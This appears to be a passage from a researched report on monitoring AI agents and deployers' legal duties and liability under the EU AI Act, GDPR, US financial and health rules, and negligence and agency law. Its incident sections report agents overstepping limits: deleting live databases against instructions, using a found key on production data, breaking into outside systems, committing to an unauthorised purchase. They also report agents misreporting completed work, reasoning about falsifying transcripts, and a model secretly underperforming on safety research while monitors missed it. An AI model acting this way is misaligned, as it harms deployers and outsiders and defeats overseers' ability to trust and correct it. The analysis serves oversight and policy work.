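After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered real companies' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the open internet. An outside partner had built all four tests.

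Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. An AI agent that helped assemble the set overlooked some transcripts. The fourth case, an intrusion into somebody else's system, happened in January. A transcript of it existed from then on, but Anthropic noticed the intrusion only in August, while gathering material to share with METR.

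Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring about Anthropic's tests, though Claude was judging transcripts of Claude.

Few deployers could repeat the exercise, because most do not keep transcripts on that scale and many could not say which of their agents had internet access. Anthropic's first search went wrong on that same point. As with OpenAI, the harm fell on outsiders, so nothing broke or went missing at Anthropic to prompt anyone to look.

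### Deleted databases

Most ordinary companies that appear in the public record are there because an agent deleted something they needed. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin posted publicly that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission. When he questioned it, the agent replied that it had deleted the database and that the data could not be restored. He tried to restore the data anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly and promised to separate development databases from live ones.

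Lemkin could see the whole conversation with the agent, and he noticed the loss quickly. But he had no barrier between the agent and the live data, since his instruction to change nothing was only text that the agent could disregard.

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports a similar case in April 2026 that was over even faster, in nine seconds. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) names the start-up as PocketOS and says the agent was doing routine work when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the production database, then deleted both the database and its backups. Both accounts are second-hand, and they disagree about who made the agent. Smith describes a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model, whereas Mallett says Anthropic operates Cursor. Mallett seems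 to have confused the maker of the model with the maker of the agent, which a company seeking compensation would need to tell apart.

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which is too short for anyone to review an alert and intervene. Monitoring could have helped only beforehand, by detecting that a key to the production database was in the code or that the agent had picked it up. Otherwise, protection had to come from narrower permissions and from backups that the same key could not delete.

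In July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unrestricted permissions. The agent reported the mistake itself, telling the developer, "The database is destroyed. It's my fault" (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). The developer therefore didn't have to find out what had happened, but backups restored only part of the data.

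The most damaging case of this kind may be one from October, in which an agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that months of work were lost. Both outlets are right to hedge with "reportedly" or "blamed", because without a log that separates the agent's actions from everyone else's, nobody can establish who deleted the files, and a person who made the mistake could easily blame the agent.

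In all four cases the owner learned of the damage quickly because the data was gone. OpenAI and Anthropic were slower to notice the intrusions because the agents' own systems kept working and the damage was elsewhere. How soon a deployer notices harm seems to depend less on the quality of its monitoring than on whether the harm falls on the deployer itself. A misdirected email, like the one in the running example, is similar to the intrusions because it disrupts nothing at the sender's end.

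### What agents report and what they did

Deployers often rely on the agent's own account of its work, as the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews did. The deletion cases show that these accounts vary in accuracy. The agent in Antipov's case gave a correct report without being asked, while Lemkin's agent admitted the deletion but wrongly said the data could not be recovered. If he had believed it, he would have lost the data.

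*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes eleven cases from a controlled study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, storage and the ability to run commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed it had not. One agent was asked to delete a confidential email but had no tool for doing so. It reset its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's server.

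The researchers were trying to provoke failures and chose which cases to describe, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often agents misreport ordinary work. It does show why reading a log of the agent's statements is a poor substitute for checking the result. In the email case, a reviewer who read the conversation would have seen a request, an action and a confirmation that were consistent with each other, and would have had to check the mail server to find the problem.

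Agents' reasoning can be more informative than their reports. In the Hugging Face case, agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and falsifying transcripts, apparently without expecting anyone to grade that part of the record. Wijk and colleagues learned much of what they did about motives from this reasoning. Many commercial products do not show it to deployers. Access to the reasoning does not guarantee detection either. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed a model secretly doing poor work on safety research.

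### An outside opinion on Anthropic's monitoring

Outside reviews can also assess a deployer's monitoring before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed, among other dangers, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Much of that risk comes from Anthropic's use of its own agents inside the company. The report describes automated monitoring that reviews the agents' activity afterwards, and measures that block actions, such as sandboxes and code reviews. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

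In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

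A low risk rating based on what an agent cannot do is short-lived, because the next model may be able to do it. The company would then need monitoring that it should have built earlier.

METR also read an internal version of the document, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check this judgement because the examples remain secret, but admissions in the public version support it. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, points out an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, in this case on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Another commentary, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a section on agents that ran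 unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's document and did not independently examine logs or transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's staff read the raw records at OpenAI but had agreed not to judge the safeguards. When they judged Anthropic's safeguards, they had only the company's description to work from. No outside reviewer has yet read the records and judged the safeguards at the same deployer, though that may change because Anthropic has announced wider access for future evaluators. An ordinary company that wants to know whether its provider monitors agents well would benefit from asking what outside reviewers were allowed to see, because a favourable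 opinion based on the provider's own document is mostly a judgement of that document rather than of the monitoring itself.

### How many cases never surface

An incident becomes a public case only if somebody notices it, traces it to an agent and makes it known. Each step removes some kinds of incident more than others. Suppose that in one year agents delete 20 live databases and open 2,000 confidential files without permission. The owners notice all 20 deletions and publicise five. They notice only 100 of the opened files and publicise one. The public record would then contain five times as many deletions as opened files, although agents opened files 100 times as often as they deleted databases.

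The figures are invented, but the real record is skewed in the same way. It includes many reports of deleted databases but very few of misdirected emails or wrongly approved refunds, which are probably much more common. The two best-documented intrusions come from AI developers that keep enormous numbers of transcripts and that the press and regulators watch closely. A medium-sized company whose agent carried out a similar intrusion might never find out, or might settle the matter quietly if it did.

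Larger collections don't remove the bias. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data security software, including a product for overseeing agents. Even if every case is accurate, the count has no denominator, and 188 cases among a thousand agents would be far more alarming than 188 among a hundred million. The collection also can't include incidents that nobody noticed. Industry surveys do have a denominator, but they miss unnoticed incidents too.

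Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts comes closest to a proper count, because it included records whether or not anyone had complained. It found four serious intrusions, but deployers cannot use that figure as a rate, because the transcripts came from testing and training, where most runs could not reach the internet, and the search covered only one kind of misconduct.

Better counts would require companies to record incidents by a common rule instead of choosing which ones to publish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for AI companies to do this and to investigate the worst cases in depth, and has documented dozens of incidents at the major developers. Such investigations depend on the companies' goodwill. Wijk and colleagues write that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting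 outsiders in affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. A register of AI developers' incidents would also provide little information about the far larger number of companies that only use agents, where an incident may leave no transcript to search.

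## Statutes and regulators: where monitoring and record-keeping are legal duties

Whether a company must keep records that are searchable after an incident depends on what its agent decides, whose data the agent handles and which industry the company is in. The EU, the UK, the US and Singapore have no general law that requires every deployer to log or monitor its agents. The EU AI Act imposes such duties for certain uses of AI. Data protection law and older rules for finance and health care impose others, whatever technology a company uses.

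### Which agents the EU AI Act's monitoring rules cover

The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. Some rules therefore apply to many ordinary agents. Since 2 August 2026, for example, transparency rules have applied to agents intended to interact with people or generate content. The duties on logging, human oversight and monitoring apply only to high-risk systems.

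A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. The classification does not depend on how powerful the underlying model is. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from an industry foundation, contrasts an agent that summarises internal documents, which may carry few duties, with one that screens job applicants, which may be high-risk. If a company connects the summariser to its hiring records and asks it to rank candidates, the classification can change although the software is the same.

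Ordinary office agents usually fall outside these duties, including the email agent in the running example and agents that pay invoices, book travel or write code for a company's website. Such agents can be dangerous to their deployers, but the Act's categories are based on risk to people's health, safety and rights. Probably none of the database deletions described earlier involved a high-risk system.

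It is hard to tell in practice which systems are high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% could not be conclusively classified. It also cites the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this approach, an office agent that a company uses only for email could formally be a high-risk system because of what its provider wrote about it.

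The Act also treats a deployer as the provider if it changes an agent's intended purpose so that the agent becomes high-risk. The company that connected the summariser to its hiring records might then have to ensure that the system has proper logging, whereas an ordinary deployer only has to keep the logs. The original provider must help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers should not adapt the system in this way. The exemption for open-source systems does not extend to high-risk ones, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

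### What the provider must build

The provider must design a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need for their monitoring.

Article 12 lists specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The last field resembles the approval field missing from the email agent's log. Article 12 does not expressly require such a field for a hiring agent, so a provider could argue that its log is appropriate to the system's purpose even if it doesn't show whether a person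 reviewed a rejection. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they are late.

Human oversight is also largely a matter of design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies;
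- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system in a safe state.

These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate", so the Act does not require a person to approve every action. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that some of these abilities are achievable for agents. A hiring agent that has already sent half of its rejection letters has no safe state to return to, because stopping it does not recall the letters. Being aware of over-reliance does not stop it, and Article 14 does not require the test with planted errors that Reid and colleagues propose.

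### What the deployer must do

The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| Provision | Duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26(1) | Take appropriate measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions | The duty is only as detailed as the instructions |
| Article 26(2) | Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | No required number of reviewers or rate of review |
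| Article 26(5) | Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions; suspend it and notify others if it may present a risk; report serious incidents immediately | Financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following their own sector's governance rules |
| Article 26(6) | Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Covers only logs under the deployer's control; other laws may set a different period |

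Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must first tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty depends on monitoring, because it begins only when the deployer identifies the incident. A company that monitors poorly may therefore have fewer incidents to report. It could still be in breach of its duty to monitor, but a regulator would first have to discover that something had gone wrong.

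Some common settings would not keep logs for even the six-month minimum. The Microsoft audit log that Topedia tested kept data for up to 180 days under the standard licence, and six calendar months are always at least 181 days. A deployer relying on that log for a high-risk agent would therefore have to export the data or buy longer storage. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so logs for an agent that affects decisions people may challenge a year later probably need to be kept for more than six months.

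Deployers must keep only the logs "under their control", but when an agent runs on a provider's platform, the provider may hold most of the records. The provider has a separate duty to keep the logs it controls, but the deployer may not be able to retrieve them. Article 26 does not make clear whether a deployer could reduce its own duty by choosing a product that leaves it with almost no logs.

Companies may also struggle to show that they comply. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover particular AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. It also says that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight, and that a company would need to name the reviewer, define what triggers an intervention,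 and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is a practitioner's judgement, not backed by survey figures, but it is consistent with the gap between policies and working controls that the surveys found.

### The new dates and the penalties

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in the listed areas, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered through product safety law. Guides written before July 2026 often give the old date.

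Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards were not ready, and many member states had not set up the authorities that would supervise companies. Keeping the original date would have forced businesses to spend heavily on compliance before they knew what it involved.

Some agents will stay outside the rules even after 2027. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For example, if a provider launches a hiring agent in October 2027 and never changes its design, a company that buys it in 2029 would have no duty under Article 26 to monitor it or keep its logs. This exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

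Few agents will remain unchanged for that long. The amendment does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant design change. Some providers, including HubSpot, choose the model for their customers, so a deployer could come under the Act because of an update it neither requested nor noticed. To rely on the exception, a deployer would need a record of when its agent first went on sale and what the provider has changed since.

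Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, and the amendment extends this to slightly larger companies, called "small mid-caps". A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk a fine of up to €3 million, while a company with the same turnover but too many employees to qualify would risk up to €15 million. National authorities can also issue warnings. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives individuals no right to sue, so a person harmed by an agent would need another legal basis, such as the revised EU Product Liability Directive.

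### Whether the Act requires too little of deployers

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act puts its most detailed duties in the wrong place. An agent's risk depends on its tools, its permissions and the setting in which it works. Much of this becomes clear only after the sale, when the deployer connects the agent to its own systems. One company might give a hiring agent read-only access to applications and have a manager decide every case, while another lets the same agent reject people by itself, which creates a much greater risk.

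On their reading, the Act nevertheless requires the deployer to do little more than observe passively and suspend use when a risk appears. The provider must specify oversight measures, but the deployer has no clear duty to put them in place. The Act largely does not cover the makers of the outside tools that an agent calls, so their obligations have to be set by contract.

The criticism of Article 26 is partly right but overstated. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which implies that they will implement them. If the instructions for a hiring agent require a person to confirm each rejection, a company that switches off confirmation would probably breach that duty. Gardhouse and colleagues reply that a general duty to follow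 instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements, and no court has settled the point.

The stronger part of the argument holds on either reading. A deployer's duty to follow the instructions is only as useful as the instructions themselves, and whoever writes them does not know which databases the agent will be able to reach. Instructions written for thousands of customers are likely to be general, so a deployer could follow them faithfully and still give its agent far more access than the task needs.

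There are also good reasons to keep deployers' duties light. When a provider improves its logging, every customer benefits, whereas a duty on deployers requires each of them to solve the problem separately. Many deployers are small and cannot inspect the model they rent. Oversight is also expensive, and Gardhouse and colleagues concede that it can undermine the reason for using an agent.

EU legislators accepted part of this case. The 2026 amendment weakened a separate duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that employees understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to help them develop that understanding. The EU said the change would ease the burden on smaller firms, citing data and stakeholder consultations. Businesses know their own costs best, but they have an incentive to describe them as high.

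Cost is a good argument against a duty to review everything an agent does. It is a much weaker argument against narrow duties concerning matters that only the deployer controls, such as listing each agent's permissions, naming an owner and recording who approved an irreversible action, because a company needs most of this information anyway to run its agents competently. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, led by Bengio and colleagues, supports some pressure of this kind, observing that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

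### Data protection law already applies

The AI Act applies alongside other EU law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) stresses that providers of agents also have obligations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act. For deployers, the GDPR is the more important of the two. It has applied since 2018 and covers any agent that handles personal data, however ordinary its task.

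Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate compliance, and this duty covers its agents' use of personal data like any other use. The GDPR does not mention agent logs or set a period for keeping them. Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk. Under Article 33, the organisation must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also document every breach, including those it does not have to report.

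The email that disclosed a customer's details to a stranger would count as a personal data breach. To decide whether to report it, the company must work out what the message contained, how many people it concerned and whether the agent had sent others like it. This might take an hour with a full trace, but without one the company may reach the reporting deadline knowing only about the message the recipient complained about. The GDPR allows the company to supply information in phases, but the extra time will not help if the company never recorded that information.

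Breaches of the GDPR's data protection principles can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For failures of security or breach reporting, the limits are €10 million or 2%. The UK GDPR has nearly the same duties, with limits of £17.5 million or 4% and £8.7 million or 2%.

Data protection law also limits how much a deployer may record. It requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act's six-month rule applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. A company that keeps full transcripts of every agent indefinitely, to be sure of meeting its record-keeping duties, may therefore break data protection law.

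### Finance and health care

Rules for US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers, are much more specific. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep copies of business communications for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. An electronic record-keeping system must either prevent anyone from rewriting or erasing records, or keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of changes. The second option resembles the tamper-evident records that Nian and colleagues recommend for agents.

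Broker-dealers must also supervise their business under Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. The rule covers the review of correspondence with customers. Firms can choose which messages to review according to risk, but they must record who reviewed a message, when, and what action followed. FINRA specifies that merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it. Several of the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues observed among software developers would fail that standard.

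FINRA confirmed in 2024 that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI. Its 2026 oversight report lists dangers including agents that act without human approval, agents that exceed their intended authority, and chains of reasoning too complicated to trace. The underlying rules are binding, but the report only suggests that firms consider monitoring agents' access to systems, tracking their actions and deciding where a person must be involved.

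The retention rule covers communications and certain business records, which are only part of what an agent produces. A firm must keep an email its agent sends to an investor. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep every database query the agent makes while writing the email, although it may need those queries to show that it supervised the agent properly.

The Security Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to insurers, most health care providers, and companies that handle patient data for them. They must have mechanisms that "record and examine" activity in systems containing electronic patient data, and must regularly review records such as audit logs. Each user also needs a unique identifier, which makes it risky to let an agent work through a nurse's login. Organisations must keep required documentation for six years, but it is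 unclear whether this applies to raw logs. Penalties depend on culpability and can reach roughly $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same provision.

### Guidance in Singapore and a revised law in Colorado

Singapore has chosen guidance over a new statute. The IMDA framework advises companies to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make named people accountable, apply technical controls, and give users the information they need to act responsibly. It is voluntary, but companies' existing legal duties still apply to whatever their agents do. The framework gives much more practical advice on agents than Article 26 does, and it can be more specific partly because nobody faces a fine for choosing another method.

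Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. The original version required deployers to run a risk management programme, assess the effects of systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and keep the assessments for at least three years. It would not have covered an agent that only writes routine emails. Legislators postponed the start date to June 2026 and then revised the law, so the 2024 text is no longer a reliable guide to a deployer's duties.

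### The same email at a bank and at a retailer

Suppose two US companies use the same email agent with the thin log described earlier, which omits the recipient, the text and the approver. The agent sends its messages through an outside service, so neither company's email archive has a copy. One company is the brokerage arm of a bank, writing to a customer about an investment account. The other is a retailer with no special regulator, writing about a delayed delivery. The last column of the table shows how the retailer's position would change in the EU or the UK.

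| Gap | Bank's brokerage arm | US retailer | Retailer in the EU or UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy of the email | Breach of the SEC's retention rule | Generally lawful | No fixed duty to keep it, but harder to demonstrate compliance |
| Nobody ever reviews the agent's messages | Probably a breach of FINRA's supervision rule | Generally lawful | Possibly inadequate security, depending on the risk |
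| No record of who reviewed the email | Breach if the firm had selected the message for review | Generally lawful | No specific duty, but weaker evidence of control |

The brokerage would be in breach even if the email were accurate and reached the right person, because the rule requires it to keep a copy. It could avoid this breach by sending the agent's messages through its ordinary email archive, without improving the agent's log. The retailer could delete every record the next day without breaking any general rule on agents. The Federal Trade Commission could act against it, though, if it had falsely told customers that a person checks each message. State privacy laws may also apply if the message discloses certain kinds of personal data.

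The EU AI Act would not change this comparison, because sending routine emails is not a high-risk use for either company. If a bank in the EU also used an agent to assess whether individuals could afford a loan, the Act's logging and oversight duties would cover that agent from December 2027. The bank could meet the monitoring part of Article 26(5) by following the governance rules that already apply to it, so the Act would add less to the bank's duties than to those of a retailer that started using an agent to screen job applicants.

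### Enforcement so far

No regulator is publicly known to have penalised a deployer specifically for failing to monitor an AI agent. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in comes closest, but it is an unresolved court case against a company that both developed and ran the agents.

Regulators have often punished organisations for failing to keep or review records of activity by people rather than AI agents. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms for failing to keep messages in which staff discussed business on personal devices. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital operator, paid $5.5 million to settle a HIPAA case in which somebody had used a former employee's login to view patient records for a year. Its failure to review records of system activity was part of the case. In 2019 the Dutch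 data protection authority fined the Haga Hospital €460,000 under the GDPR for weak access controls and for checking its access logs too rarely. A court later reduced the fine.

Given these cases, a regulator would probably treat failure to monitor an agent as an ordinary lapse in supervision or security, and would not need a law about AI to do so. Its decision might barely mention that the user was software. There may already be a few such decisions that nobody has counted as agent cases.

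The absence of known penalties is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the AI Act's duties do not apply yet, most deployments are recent, and investigations take years. Regulators also depend heavily on complaints and on companies' own reports, which a deployer with poor monitoring is less able to make. Regulators may still lack capacity after 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues report that member states were still deciding how to staff their authorities, and that a German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body.

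## Court claims: when an unseen action makes the deployer liable

People harmed by an agent can sue the deployer themselves without waiting for a regulator. In a negligence claim, they allege that the company was careless, so the quality of its monitoring matters a great deal. Under other rules, the company is liable for what the agent did on its behalf, however closely the company monitored it. Which rules American courts will apply to agents remains unsettled, according to a June 2026 overview by the law firm FKKS.

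None of the cases below has led to a final judgment that a company monitored an AI agent carelessly. A Canadian ruling about an airline's chatbot comes closest. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about barges, tugs and employees, and a court may not accept every comparison.

### What the customer has to prove in negligence

Suppose the customer whose details went to a stranger sues the company that ran the email agent. The customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate.

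California law imposes a broad duty of care. The California Legislature's analysis of a recent bill summarised existing law as making everyone responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Courts in the US and England narrow the duty when a loss is purely financial, and usually require a special relationship between the parties. A customer who entrusted personal data to the company can point to such a relationship, but a supplier who lost a sale because of what the email disclosed probably cannot.

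Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about, so it would not be enough for the company to reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular email. They argue that deployers know or ought to know such harm can happen, because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the deployer. They rely mainly on Australian and English law, though American courts often reason in a similar way.

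The argument that the harm was foreseeable is strong for a misdirected email, since people have always sent emails to the wrong address. It is weaker for more unusual failures. A retailer could hardly have foreseen that its email agent would discover an unknown flaw in another company's server and break in. Claimants will describe the harm in general terms and companies will describe it in specific ones, and the outcome may depend on which description the judge accepts.

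Causation may be the customer's biggest problem, because a failure to monitor causes harm only if monitoring would have prevented it. A weekly review of the logs would not have stopped the email. But suppose the agent made the same mistake in 40 emails over two weeks, and a review after the first week would have revealed it. Customers affected in the second week can blame the missing review. Those affected in the first week have to argue that the company should have checked emails before sending them, for example by requiring human approval. The company could respond that a tired reviewer would have approved the email anyway, but it would then be admitting that its own controls do not work.

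### When leaving out monitoring is careless

The best-known American test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a failure to keep watch. In January 1944 a barge in New York harbour broke loose after a tug's crew adjusted its lines, struck a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and the court reduced what the owner could recover.

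Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so P is best read as how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

Suppose that monitoring an agent costs $150,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $5 million loss from 6% to 2%. The expected loss falls by $200,000, from $300,000 to $100,000. That is more than monitoring costs, so not monitoring looks careless. If the chance falls only to 4%, the saving is $100,000 and not monitoring looks reasonable. The saving equals the cost when monitoring lowers the chance by three percentage points.

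The result also depends on what else the company has done. Suppose it could instead require a person to approve every email containing customer data, for $30,000 a year.

| Precaution | Annual cost | Chance of loss | Expected saving | Leaving it out looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, if effective | $150,000 | 6% to 2% | $200,000 | Careless |
| Monitoring, if less effective | $150,000 | 6% to 4% | $100,000 | Reasonable |
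| Approval step alone | $30,000 | 6% to 3% | $150,000 | Careless |
| Effective monitoring added to the approval step | $150,000 | 3% to 2% | $50,000 | Reasonable |

A company with the approval step can therefore defend its decision not to buy full monitoring, even if monitoring would have been worth its cost without that step. But claimants choose which missing precaution to complain about, and a good lawyer will look for the cheapest one that would have prevented the harm. For the misdirected email, that might be a filter comparing the recipient's address with the customer's file.

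The $5 million must include everyone's losses, so a company can be misled if it budgets only for its own. If the company would bear only $1 million and its customers the rest, spending $150,000 on effective monitoring would reduce the company's own expected losses by $40,000 a year. It would save money by not monitoring, but a court applying Hand's test would still count the other $4 million. The burden must also be counted in full, including reviewers' wages, the delay when a monitor stops harmless actions, and the privacy risk of storing another copy of customers' data.

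The probability of a loss is the hardest number to find. At a 6% annual chance, a company would wait about 17 years on average for one such loss, so it cannot tell from its own history whether monitoring lowers the chance to 2% or 4%. Survey respondents count incidents inconsistently, and public collections of incidents don't record how many agents were in use. Each side's expert could produce a credible estimate that favours the client. Judges and juries seldom do the arithmetic. They weigh the same considerations loosely, and the test is most useful in extreme cases, such as when an agent can pay any supplier any amount and a spending limit would have cost almost nothing.

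### Custom and published standards

When the numbers are uncertain, courts look at what similar companies do. A deployer without a full record of its agents' actions could point out that only 28% of organisations in the Strata survey were able to trace agents' actions reliably everywhere. This is relevant evidence, but a court could still hold the deployer liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. With working radios, the crews would have heard the weather forecast, but tug owners did not generally supply them. Hand, again writing for the court, held the owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

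Radios were cheap and reliable by then, but a deployer could argue that tools for tracing agents across several products are neither. The argument is stronger for complete tracing than for a list of agents or a separate account for each agent, because established technology can already provide both.

FKKS expect the standard of care to change quickly as practice matures, so running a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight might look reasonable today and negligent later. A court should judge the company by what was reasonable when the agent acted, but a 2026 incident may come to trial in 2029, before jurors who are used to 2029 tools. A company that keeps a dated note of which controls it considered, and why it rejected some, will be better able to show that its choices were reasonable at the time.

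Published guidance influences the standard of care but does not determine it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice on human approval and IMDA's framework do not bind a retailer, but a claimant can use both to show that the danger was known and a precaution was available. Binding rules carry more weight, even when they give individuals no right to sue. In 2014 the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the HIPAA rules could help define reasonable care in a patient's negligence claim against a medical practice that had disclosed her records.

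A company's own rules can also count against it. If its policy requires a person to approve every email containing customer data and staff switched that step off, the customer can argue that the company knew what reasonable care required. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep policies vague. But a company without a policy has to explain why it gave an agent access to customer records without deciding how to supervise it, which may be no easier to defend.

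### When the company is bound however well it monitored

Good monitoring is no complete answer to claims under agency law, the body of rules about one party acting for another. Its vocabulary is confusing here because a legal agent is a person or company, while an AI agent is software and cannot be sued. FKKS expect courts to ask whether the company behind the software authorised what it did. The company may have given authority in three ways:

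- **Actual authority** comes from instructions, settings and permissions, or from a habit of letting the agent do a certain kind of task.
- **Apparent authority** exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the company did, that the agent may act for it.
- **Ratification** happens afterwards, when the company knowingly accepts the benefit of an act it had not authorised.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a real case in which a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to arrange access but not to buy a sponsorship. No court decided whether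 he was legally bound, which would depend on what the organisers could reasonably believe he had authorised.

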